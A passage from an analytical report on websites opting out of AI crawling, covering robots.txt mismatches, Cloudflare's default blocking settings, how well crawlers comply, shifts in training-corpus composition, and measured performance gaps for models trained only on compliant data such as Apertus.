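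Across the counts, site owners block training crawlers more often than retrieval crawlers. In the top million sites, 10.6 percent blocked the training crawler GPTBot, and 6.5 percent blocked the retrieval crawler ChatGPT-User. Only three of the 569 startups blocked an AI search crawler, while 15 blocked a training crawler and left all the AI search crawlers open. A single blocking rate for "AI crawlers" therefore hides a distinction that many owners make.

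### Contradictory rules and crawlers that do not exist

These counts rely on robots.txt, which is often a poor guide to what a site's owner wants. Longpre and colleagues found some sites that forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt, and others that have a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. They put the first mismatch at 35.1 percent and the second at 20.3 percent. It's unclear what these are percentages of, since the same audit found that nearly all of C4's largest sites had both documents by 2024.

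Some sites' terms permit noncommercial use, but their robots.txt blocks crawlers entirely or in part. The owners probably meant to stop companies, but a university researcher's crawler that obeys robots.txt must stay out too, even though the terms would allow it in.

Many site owners also block the best-known AI crawlers but miss others. A site that wants to refuse all AI training has to write a separate entry for every crawler of every developer (Deutscher 2026, *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard*). The planned common signal is meant to remove the need for this. Among sites that barred at least one of the organisations in the 2024 audit, 91.5 percent barred OpenAI, but only about 52 percent barred Meta or Cohere. The owners who left Meta out probably copied a short list, or wrote one before Meta's crawler was well known, rather than choosing to let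 Meta train on their pages.

Some rules name crawlers that nobody runs. In the 2024 audit, 4.5 percent of sites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot. Anthropic told the researchers that neither of the first two names was its own, and the researchers couldn't find out where those names came from. These site owners had tried to opt out and failed, since ClaudeBot could fetch their pages without breaking any rule.

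The mistake also appears in research. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 6.1 percent of the top million sites block Anthropic's crawler for user requests, but they looked for the name Claude-Web instead of Claude-User. Their figure measures how many owners tried to keep Anthropic out under a name it does not recognise, not how many sites have closed to Claude-User.

Some sites disallow a crawler in robots.txt but let it through their firewall, according to Lee's *Say it once*, a Cloudflare post from August 2026. Lee says some crawlers treat this mismatch as a reason to ignore robots.txt.

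### Active blocking and Cloudflare's changing defaults

More than 20 percent of web domains use Cloudflare, and few owners change default settings, so the company's default can close or open many sites to AI crawlers at once. Cloudflare has changed its choice of default several times.

In July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default "unless they pay creators for content". A year later it replaced its single category of AI bots with three. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, define Search as indexing pages to answer later questions, Agent as acting for a person in real time, and Training as collecting text to train or fine-tune a model. They wrote that from 15 September 2026, new domains would block Training and Agent crawlers on pages with advertising, reasoning that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page.

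The July plan also covered Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, which gather pages for both search and training. Cloudflare intended to treat these mixed crawlers according to the strictest rule that applied to them, so any customer who had blocked training would have blocked Google's search crawler as well. Lee and Becker thought Google, Microsoft and Apple should run separate crawlers for search and training, and the plan would have put real pressure on them to do so. Customers would also have risked dropping out of search results because of a setting they had chosen for another reason.

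Cloudflare backed down on both parts. Under the August revision, a new customer who says that a site earns money from advertising starts with training disallowed, and every other new customer starts with no AI restrictions at all. Then, on 15 September, Cloudflare introduced a setting that refuses training without giving up search, as Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports. Accounts written before then, Chowdhury's among them, still describe the July plan. Customers can now choose between four settings for training:

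| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Approved mixed crawlers, such as Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search; robots.txt asks them not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, and so lost to search |

The second setting blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Googlebot still receives the page, so the owner has to trust Google to honor the request not to train on it. Microsoft doesn't expect to support the new robots.txt rule until early 2027, so for the first few months Bingbot can collect pages from sites that disallow training without yet reading the rule.

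Cloudflare attaches conditions to this trust. To keep access to sites that disallow training, the operator of a mixed crawler has to respect a no-training rule in robots.txt, let owners opt out of AI summaries, show them which of their pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's search results. PPC Land noted in August that no major operator offered such page-by-page reports. Less than a month later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. It is unclear how much of the reporting was already working by then. If owners do get the reports, they will be able to see what happened to a page after a crawler took it, which robots.txt has never let them do.

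According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, mixed crawlers made over 36 percent of the crawler requests the company could classify in June 2026, and crawlers that only collect training data made another 52 percent.

Counts based on robots.txt miss sites that rely only on active blocking. Rijo reports that 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, while under 1 percent block search. The 17 percent is about twice the share of robots.txt files Cloudflare reads that disallow GPTBot, though the two figures cover different sites. Blocking with one click in a dashboard is easier than editing a text file, and some of the 17 percent may never have clicked if they joined while blocking was the default.

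Future counts of robots.txt restrictions could err in the opposite direction. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync, announced in August 2026 and switched on by default for new customers, writes a customer's dashboard settings into robots.txt and keeps the list of crawler names up to date. This should fix missing and invented names, but it will also increase the number of restrictive files even if no owner has become more hostile to AI. Mehri and colleagues found the markers of an automatically managed Cloudflare section in only one of the 496 files they could read, so the effect had barely begun among startups in October.

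### Whether crawlers obey

Nobody can tell from a robots.txt file whether crawlers follow it. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 by putting controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recording how often bots that identified themselves fetched the file and followed its rules. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary of the results, compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, although the strict rules are the ones site owners care about most. A crawler could look fairly compliant on average because it slows down when asked, yet still collect pages from a site that has barred it.

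The best-known training crawlers did much better than this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, found that the AI crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected robots.txt. A few large, closely watched operators can have a good record even when bots in general have a mediocre one. These operators publish their crawlers' names, and publishers' lawyers have a strong incentive to catch them ignoring a rule.

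Retrieval crawlers have a worse record. PPC Land reports an August 2026 measurement by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, in which 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Sulzberger cites a figure of about 30 percent, though the two aren't directly comparable. TollBit also has a commercial interest in showing publishers that robots.txt isn't enough. Still, a rate near either figure would mean that disallowing retrieval crawlers often fails.

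Whether some of these visits count as violations depends on what one thinks robots.txt is for. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, so a visit to a disallowed page is consistent with the company's policy, though a publisher would count it as a breach. OpenAI's reason for the exemption has some merit, since a browser doesn't check robots.txt either when its user clicks a link. But a browser shows the reader the publisher's page, including its advertisements, while a chatbot may pass on only the answer.

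In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages without identifying itself from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity denied that it was training models, but that doesn't address the accusation that it fetched disallowed pages. Longpre and colleagues noted similar accusations against several developers in 2024. They couldn't confirm them, but thought the companies might be treating an opt-out from training as if it didn't cover fetching pages for users.

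The developers' claim that the opt-out works is largely right for their own training crawlers, but much less certain for retrieval. Even if a training crawler obeys perfectly, a page can still reach the training data by another path. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti consider a site that bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. If a user asks ChatGPT about an article on that site, the text may end up in the conversation, and if the developer later trains on conversations without filtering them, the model may learn from the article. They describe this as a possibility and do not report observing it.

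All these tests identify a crawler mainly by the name it gives, which can make the results misleading. If someone else uses GPTBot's name and ignores robots.txt, OpenAI looks less compliant than it is. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite research that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to such impostors. A crawler that gives no name, or poses as an ordinary visitor, may not be counted in the figures for AI crawlers. Nobody knows how much training text is collected this way, and site owners can't reduce it by adding another line to robots.txt.

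## How blocking changes what is in training corpora

Blocking AI crawlers shifts the mix of sources in training corpora only when some kinds of website block more than others. If every kind blocked at the same rate, the corpora would shrink but keep roughly the same mix. Masnick fears that uneven blocking will shift the mix away from careful journalism. Researchers have found that some kinds of site block far more than others, but they have much less evidence that this has changed the text developers train on.

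### An invented corpus of 1,000 tokens

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 tokens of news, 900 from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites, and blocking removes 60 percent of the reputable text and 9.1 percent of the misinformation.

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from reputable sites | 900 | 540 | 360 |
| Tokens from misinformation sites | 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| All tokens | 1,000 | 549.1 | 450.9 |
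| Misinformation share | 10% | | 20.2% |

The share of misinformation doubles even though its amount falls slightly. The effect on a model depends on whether the developer replaces the lost text. If the developer uses only the 451 tokens that remain, the model trains on slightly less misinformation. If the developer restores the total to 1,000 tokens with more text of the same mix, the model trains on about 200 tokens of misinformation instead of 100. If misinformation starts at only 1 percent of the corpus, it ends at 2.2 percent.

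The two blocking rates come from real sites, but applying them to tokens requires several assumptions. The first is that sites that block have as much text, on average, as sites of the same kind that don't. The second is that they block the crawler that supplies this corpus, and that the crawler obeys the block. The third is that the developer has no older copies of the pages and no licence for them. The last is that the filters developers run on raw crawls treat both kinds of site alike, which is doubtful because developers design them to remove poor text.

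### Who blocks: reputable and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 4,079 news sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that rates news outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. Their 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and their 710 misinformation sites had low ones. Among sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0 percent of the reputable group and 9.1 percent of the misinformation group closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler. Including working sites without a valid file lowers the figures to about 58 and 7 percent.

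Barring "at least one AI crawler" is a low bar for a claim about corpora. For FineWeb and other corpora made from Common Crawl, the rate that matters is the one for CCBot. The researchers traced both crawlers through old robots.txt files in the Internet Archive:

| Date | Reputable sites barring GPTBot | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
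| January 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Reputable sites had mostly finished blocking GPTBot by May 2024 but kept adding blocks on CCBot for another year. With the May 2025 rates for CCBot, the misinformation share in the hypothetical corpus rises to 17 percent instead of 20. CCBot is also the most blocked crawler in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, where 41.3 percent of the sites covered block it.

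Popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers and more content worth protecting, so popularity might explain the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked this by comparing the popularity ranks of the sites that block in each group. The groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular websites and diverged below that, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. Popularity may still explain part of it. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in the top 10,000, four (29 percent) blocked at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites as a whole, though 14 sites are too few to support a firm conclusion.

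Misinformation sites are also less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When the researchers requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 25.6 percent of misinformation sites and 24.8 percent of reputable sites refused. Few of the misinformation sites had declared this refusal in robots.txt. Of the 56 that refused both of the Anthropic names the researchers tried, only one disallowed both in the file. The researchers did not test CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, this way. If it meets similar refusals, the gap between misinformation and reputable sites in what Common Crawl can collect is narrower than robots.txt files indicate. *Web Crawl Refusals*, a presentation on a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2023, looked only at sites that had not disallowed CCBot and found that some refused it by other means.

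### Whether the gap depends on one rater

A critic could object that the comparison depends on MBFC's opinion of which outlets are reputable. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of MBFC and NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability. The raters mostly agreed on which sites are better than others, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.32 to 0.86.

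The raters agreed less about where to set the cutoff. On a common scale from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers score below 0.6, compared with 29 percent of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Part of the difference is because the raters chose different sites.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues avoid most of this trouble by comparing the sites MBFC rates highest with those it rates lowest and leaving out the middle. Another rater would move some sites into or out of the middle, but would seldom move one from top to bottom. Their result therefore probably doesn't depend much on the choice of MBFC, but it also doesn't apply to the many outlets in between.

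NewsGuard's own staff had found a similar gap in September 2024 among the 500 news sites with the most reader engagement (Brewster, Fishman and Glick, 2024, *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*). Of the 414 sites that NewsGuard rates as high quality, 67 percent barred at least one of seven AI crawlers, compared with 37 percent of the 63 medium-quality sites and 9 percent of the 23 low-quality ones. Since all 500 sites are popular, this is also some evidence that the gap does not only reflect size.

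But the 9 percent figure represents two of 23 sites, and one of them was MSNBC. NewsGuard gave MSNBC 49.5 points out of 100, while Lin and colleagues' combined rating puts it in the middle. NewsGuard also licenses its data to AI companies to improve their chatbots' answers, so it benefits if those companies believe their chatbots have a problem with bad sources. According to the article's headline, chatbots are relying on low-quality sites instead, but robots.txt files can't show that.

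### Political leaning and the text of FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that blocking varied with political leaning. In 2025, 58.0 percent of politically neutral news outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. The rate was 34.2 percent for all news outlets and 55 percent for those with high factual reporting.

The political gap and the quality gap partly overlap, so one can't simply add their effects. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.35 between a news site's quality score and its position on a left-to-right scale, and the more reliable sites cluster near the centre. In the MBFC comparison, the definition of the reputable group creates the overlap, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues included only outlets at or near the political centre and outlets that MBFC labels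 pro-science.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a second measure, which doesn't rely on expert opinions of outlets. It places about 15,000 web domains on a scale according to whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. GPTBot was barred by 18.5 percent of the domains that both parties shared in similar proportions, and by about 7 percent of the domains at each end of the scale, which they call hyperpartisan. The difference is recent, since in September 2022, before the backlash against AI crawlers, 2.6 percent of the balanced domains and 3.0 percent of the skewed ones barred CCBot.

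They also measured the text itself. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from hyperpartisan domains rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent, a relative increase of about 12 percent. These are probably percentages of the text from domains on the scale, not of all FineWeb's text, since a few thousand domains could hardly supply over a quarter of it.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report much larger changes. They compare text from before and after 2023 and find that the representation of hyperpartisan domains grew by 54.6 percent on the left and 43.5 percent on the right, while that of balanced domains fell by 11.3 percent. Growth of even 43.5 percent would raise a 27.7 percent share to about 40 percent, not 31. If all these figures are shares of the same text, the larger changes are consistent with each other only if hyperpartisan domains began with between 17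 and 21 percent of it. The periods differ, so an unusually partisan 2020 might explain some of the discrepancy, but the published percentages aren't enough to reconcile the two results. The smaller result is safer to use because the paper gives its starting and final values.

A rough calculation, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't make, suggests that blocking could produce a change of the smaller size. If the 2020 mix of 27.7 percent hyperpartisan and 72.3 percent balanced text lost 7 percent of its hyperpartisan text and 18.5 percent of its balanced text, the hyperpartisan share would rise to 30.4 percent, close to the 31.0 percent they measured. The match may be luck. The calculation assumes that the sites that block have an average amount of text, and it uses the rates for GPTBot, although they report similar results for CCBot. They rightly present their own figures "without inferring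 causation", because several other things changed between 2020 and 2025.

The measure is based on who shares a site rather than what the site publishes, so "hyperpartisan" is also too strong a word for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared five million sentences from each group to find pairs of words that occur together unusually often. On the left, these included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency. On the right, they included "Jesus" with "God". Some of this text probably comes from universities and churches, so a corpus with more of it does not necessarily contain more propaganda.

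Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline over the period in FineWeb's educational quality either, as measured by a classifier that scores how useful each text would be in teaching. That counts against any general claim that blocking leaves developers with low-quality text. It is weaker evidence about news, because the score doesn't test whether an article is true or politically balanced. FineWeb could lose many reliable newspapers and keep its score if textbooks and encyclopaedia pages stayed.

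### Other reasons the mix could change

Blocking certainly removes some important sources. Zhang (2025) asked about New York Times articles in *Questions on News Common Crawl data*, a thread on Common Crawl's forum. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that its crawler had fetched the paper's pages until the Times disallowed it in robots.txt. It is much harder to show that blocking changed a whole corpus.

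Common Crawl's own choices also affect what is in training corpora. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who work for Common Crawl, explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that each crawl covers two to three billion addresses and prioritizes well-linked sites. In their model, a stable core of these sites appears in crawl after crawl, while the sites in a surrounding shell come and go. If Common Crawl changes how it selects pages, or the links between sites change, FineWeb can change too, even if no site owner edits a robots.txt. Developers can't correct this afterwards, because filtering can't recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

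Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register, and 7,787 answered. Of these, 5,777 were missing from Common Crawl's crawls of July to September 2026. Sites that block CCBot made up 2.75 percent of the missing sites and 0.35 percent of the recorded ones, so blocking does keep sites out.

But over 97 percent of the missing sites had no rule naming CCBot. A few may have blocked all crawlers or refused CCBot at the server, but most were probably small sites that Common Crawl never got to. Blocking should matter more for large newspapers, whose links would otherwise bring the crawler back every time.

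The number of articles added each month to Common Crawl's separate news collection has fallen, which blocking may partly explain. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed all 1.36 billion of the collection's articles from August 2016 to April 2026 for *Infini-News*. The monthly count peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from around the middle of 2023. They point to the many news sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and warn that the later years may underrepresent those sites. They don't claim that the blocks caused the drop, because they did not compare each site's article count with its robots.txt.

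Given the dates, the decline could also have another cause. In September 2023, fewer than 5 percent of the reputable sites in the MBFC comparison blocked CCBot, and most of the increase came over the following months. The blocks could explain a decline that winter much better than one that began in the summer. This collection finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so it would also shrink if publishers dropped or changed those.

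Meanwhile, the share of web pages with text that a language model wrote or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent in August 2026, according to estimates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The estimates are based on a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the errors of AI-writing detectors. The figure was 11.6 percent for the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Financial Times, and 27.5 percent for the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites.

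A change like the one in FineWeb could also come from sites publishing more. If a partisan site uses AI to publish three times as many articles, its share of the next corpus can grow even if no newspaper blocks crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's totals don't separate the effect of this extra output from the effect of other sites withdrawing.

Blocking can't account for much of the rise in AI text. If AI text is on 22 percent of pages and a tenth of the human-written pages then disappear, the AI share rises only to about 24 percent.

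### Old copies and recent events

Blocking has less effect on training corpora as long as developers can still download crawls made before it began. Digital Content Next, a trade body for US digital publishers, has demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting publishers' pages and remove the copies it already holds, according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

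In the invented corpus, old copies limit the effect of blocking. Suppose a developer combines eight crawls of 1,000 tokens each from before the blocking with two later crawls that would have been the same size without it. Misinformation makes up 11 percent of the combined text, only slightly more than the 10 percent before the blocking.

However, the loss is concentrated in coverage of recent events. For an event that only the last two crawls could cover, such as an election in 2025, the misinformation share is still 20 percent. A model trained on this corpus would learn about recent events from a narrower and less reliable selection of sources than the wide range of newspapers that cover older events. A study that measures only the average across the whole corpus could easily miss this.

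Some developers delete text they collected before a site objected. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a Polish language model, describes a policy of excluding every source that reserves its rights. If a source does so after its text has entered the corpus, the developers remove the text from all future versions of the model. The Apertus developers also apply later objections to earlier crawls. Such a policy gives site owners much more of what they ask for, but it also removes old articles that would have diluted the shift caused by blocking. The mix of the whole corpus therefore moves closer to that of the newest crawls. Bielik's developers also use ready-made collections, including FineWeb, so a complete removal would have to include the copies in those too.

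### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence concerns English, because MBFC concentrates on English-language outlets and FineWeb is an English corpus. Lawenda's October 2026 survey of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites suggests that blocking may remove quite different kinds of text in other languages.

Only 0.70 percent of the German sites and 3.82 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. On the Czech list, 78 percent of the opt-outs came from one default setting at Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced the setting in August or early September 2026. Czech corpora that respect these opt-outs will therefore lose mainly product pages, at least for now. These figures cover all types of websites, so they don't measure how much Czech journalism the corpora will lose.

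Shoptet's default adds a line to robots.txt that permits search and refuses AI training but, unlike a newspaper's block, doesn't tell CCBot to stay away. Common Crawl therefore still collects the shops. The Czech sites it crawls most regularly have a higher opt-out rate than the others, mainly because so many of them are shops on such platforms. The shops' pages are left out of a training corpus only if the developer looks for the line and honours it, so two developers who start from the same crawl can end up with noticeably different Czech corpora.

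Measuring opt-outs from the crawl itself undercounts them. In Slovakia, a list of sites made from Common Crawl misses about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that bar CCBot rarely get onto the list. The list also overstates the importance of platform defaults, which account for 71 percent of its opt-outs but only 30 percent of those in the random sample from the register.

In a language with few publishers, one site owner's decision to block crawlers can change the corpus. The news collection that Lazzaroni and colleagues processed has 9,000 to 10,000 Irish-language articles from almost ten years, or around 80 a month. A single news site could supply most of those, and could stop supplying them by adding two lines to its robots.txt.

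## Whether obeying opt-outs makes models worse

A model can do without a newspaper's pages if the same facts appear on pages that stay in the corpus. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tried to measure how often that works. Their measure, which they call the data compliance gap, is the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on a compliant corpus, which leaves out the pages of sites that have opted out. If the first model answers 60 percent of a set of medical questions correctly and the second 57 percent, the gap on those questions is 3 percentage points. The gap can vary with the subject, the model's size and the amount of training.

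### Two ways to measure the gap

The direct way to measure the effect of obeying opt-outs is to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the opted-out pages. This gives an exact answer for that kind of model, but it requires paying for two complete training runs.

The method that needs less computing power starts with one model trained on the compliant corpus. Near the end of training, the researchers copy the model, then finish one copy on compliant pages only and the other with excluded pages added back. During this last stage, called the cooldown, the training software makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. The result only approximates the gap, because the second copy is trained on the excluded pages briefly and late. But the method resembles a choice developers have in practice, which is to obey opt-outs for most of the training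 and add licensed text at the end.

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, for both methods. They removed every page that was off limits to any of 11 AI-related crawlers, or to crawlers in general, under its site's robots.txt as of January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages, but the overall mix of subjects barely changed. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

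### Almost no gap on general knowledge

The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 100 billion tokens each. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the corpus, whether or not those publishers had opted out, which cut roughly another 4 percent of the tokens.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Full corpus | Compliant corpus | Compliant, no news publishers |
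|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely next sentence) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

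The compliant model's slightly higher average comes entirely from WinoGrande. Without that benchmark, the full-corpus model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Both differences could be due to chance, because only one model was trained on each corpus, and even two models trained on the same corpus would score slightly differently.

All three models score close to chance on CommonsenseQA, so those scores can't be used to compare their knowledge. ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag provide better evidence, because the models score well above chance on them, and the full and compliant versions are within a point of each other. These results are good support for the limited claim that a small model loses little general knowledge when its developer removes these pages.

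### Tables, false claims and medicine

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The compliant model did noticeably worse on questions about facts from tables, lists and databases, and on questions that use claims altered to mislead a model. The researchers suspect that the excluded science and medical sites hold many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation. Removing the news publishers caused no drop on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where one would expect news to matter most.

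The cooldown experiments found a gap in medicine. They took the 50 sites that had lost the most pages and added back the medical ones, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, separately from the news sites and the maths and science sites. They used one model trained on 100 billion tokens and another trained on 1.7 trillion.

| Test | Total training | Compliant only | With excluded medical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
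| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 100 billion tokens | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio, health and science claims | 100 billion tokens | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio, health and science claims | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5 | 46.9 |

In the longer run, adding news or maths pages instead changed the PubMedQA score by only 0.2 points, so the medical gain of 1.6 points is probably real. The shorter run shows no clear gain. Across Pinocchio as a whole, however, Fan and colleagues report that the gap became less prominent in the longer run. Their results therefore don't support a firm prediction about whether the gap grows or shrinks with more training.

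The cooldown runs showed no consistent benefit from adding news back, but they were a weak test because they added very little news, and only late in training. The excluded medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites, which included the BBC and the Times, about 1 billion. The researchers mixed them into a compliant corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens in their natural proportions. Even the longer cooldown of 100 billion tokens would therefore have contained about 220 million tokens of medical text and only 22 million of news.

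### Copies of excluded articles

The gap is small partly because opting out removes a site's pages but not other sites' copies of them. Fan and colleagues searched the corpus for pages that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens (a 50-gram) with pages from three of the excluded sites.

| Excluded site | Matching pages in full corpus | Matching pages in compliant corpus |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
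| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

For the Times, the share of matching pages fell by only a quarter. If an opt-out removed all of a site's text, the last column would be zero. The researchers found a Times report about a Google and NASA laboratory on a personal site, and part of a Times opinion piece quoted on the entertainment site Unilad. Neither site had opted out.

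The figures somewhat overstate how much excluded writing survives. A fifty-word match may be only a quotation rather than an article, and some of the matching text did not originate on the excluded site. For example, Medical Xpress republishes university press releases and agency reports that other sites also carry, and one of the Stack Exchange matches was a verse of Poe's "The Raven".

Still, the copies make the small gap less reassuring for publishers. Obeying robots.txt makes a model only slightly worse partly because copies of the blocked articles remain in the corpus. Removing those copies too might widen the gap, but nobody has measured this.

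Obeying opt-outs reduced how much Times text the models reproduced. The researchers gave each model the first 256 tokens of each article in a sample of 12,800 from the Times, then compared its continuation with the original. Their score for the longest matching passage was 23.1 for the full-corpus model and 21.3 for the compliant one. Model size appears to matter more, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, scored 31.0.

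The compliant model also scored slightly lower on 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Times articles, answering 27.5 percent correctly against 28.9 percent for the full-corpus model. Fan and colleagues treat this as a loss of knowledge, but with 1,000 questions a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance, and guessing would give 25 percent. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens reached 30.2 percent, so more training on permitted pages can make up for at least this much. OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent without being given the articles to read. It may have learned the answers from the Times, from other sites or from both, and experiments on small models can't show which.

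### Apertus: applying new opt-outs to old crawls

The Apertus models, built by a Swiss project whose leaders also worked on the compliance-gap study, are a much larger attempt to obey opt-outs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team selected the million English websites and the million in other languages that supplied the most text, then downloaded each site's robots.txt in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers from a page, the team deleted that page from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. The filter removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

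When the team could not get a site's robots.txt, it kept the pages. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the newer models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, and lost about 2 percent of it. They calculated that keeping only images from sites in their robots.txt database would have removed roughly 96 percent. A claim that compliance removes little data therefore depends on treating an unavailable robots.txt as permission.

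Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 percent of them in languages other than English. On a set of general language tests, the 8B model averaged 65.8, against 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model did well on the same kind of test but fell behind on knowledge, scoring 65.2 on MMLU, against 75.9 for Llama 3.1 70B and 71.9 for OLMo 2, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters.

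Opt-outs could have caused that shortfall if large models benefit more from the excluded pages than small ones do. But Xu and colleagues found another likely cause. The 70B model's learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model, had probably been too low. They doubled it when they trained the model further for version 1.5, and its score on a version of MMLU rose from 61.8 to 67.0 under the same opt-out rule. They also changed the training text, which may explain some of the gain.

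Version 1.5, released in October 2026, is the largest recent test of models built this way. These are the averages before any tuning for chat:

| Model | Parameters | General language | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | 66.6 | 43.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 61.9 | 42.6 |
| Marin | 8 billion | 67.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 69.6 | 60.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 69.8 | 47.3 |
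| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 51.5 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 70.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 73.3 | 67.7 |

All of these models except Qwen3.5 are fully open, meaning that their developers publish the training data as well as the model. On knowledge, the smaller Apertus matches the other fully open models, and the larger one is slightly behind them. All of them are far behind Qwen3.5. OLMo and Marin trail it by nearly as much as Apertus does, and their developers are not known for deleting pages retroactively, so opt-outs are unlikely to be the main reason Apertus trails it. Qwen3.5's developers may have had more text, better text or better methods, but they don't publish the data an outsider would need to tell these explanations apart.

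None of this measures the compliance gap, because Apertus differs from every model in the table in its languages and training method as well as its corpus. Its training objective also skips some tokens to prevent the model from memorizing passages. Apertus does show that a publicly funded team can obey opt-outs and still build a large model competitive with other fully open ones.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

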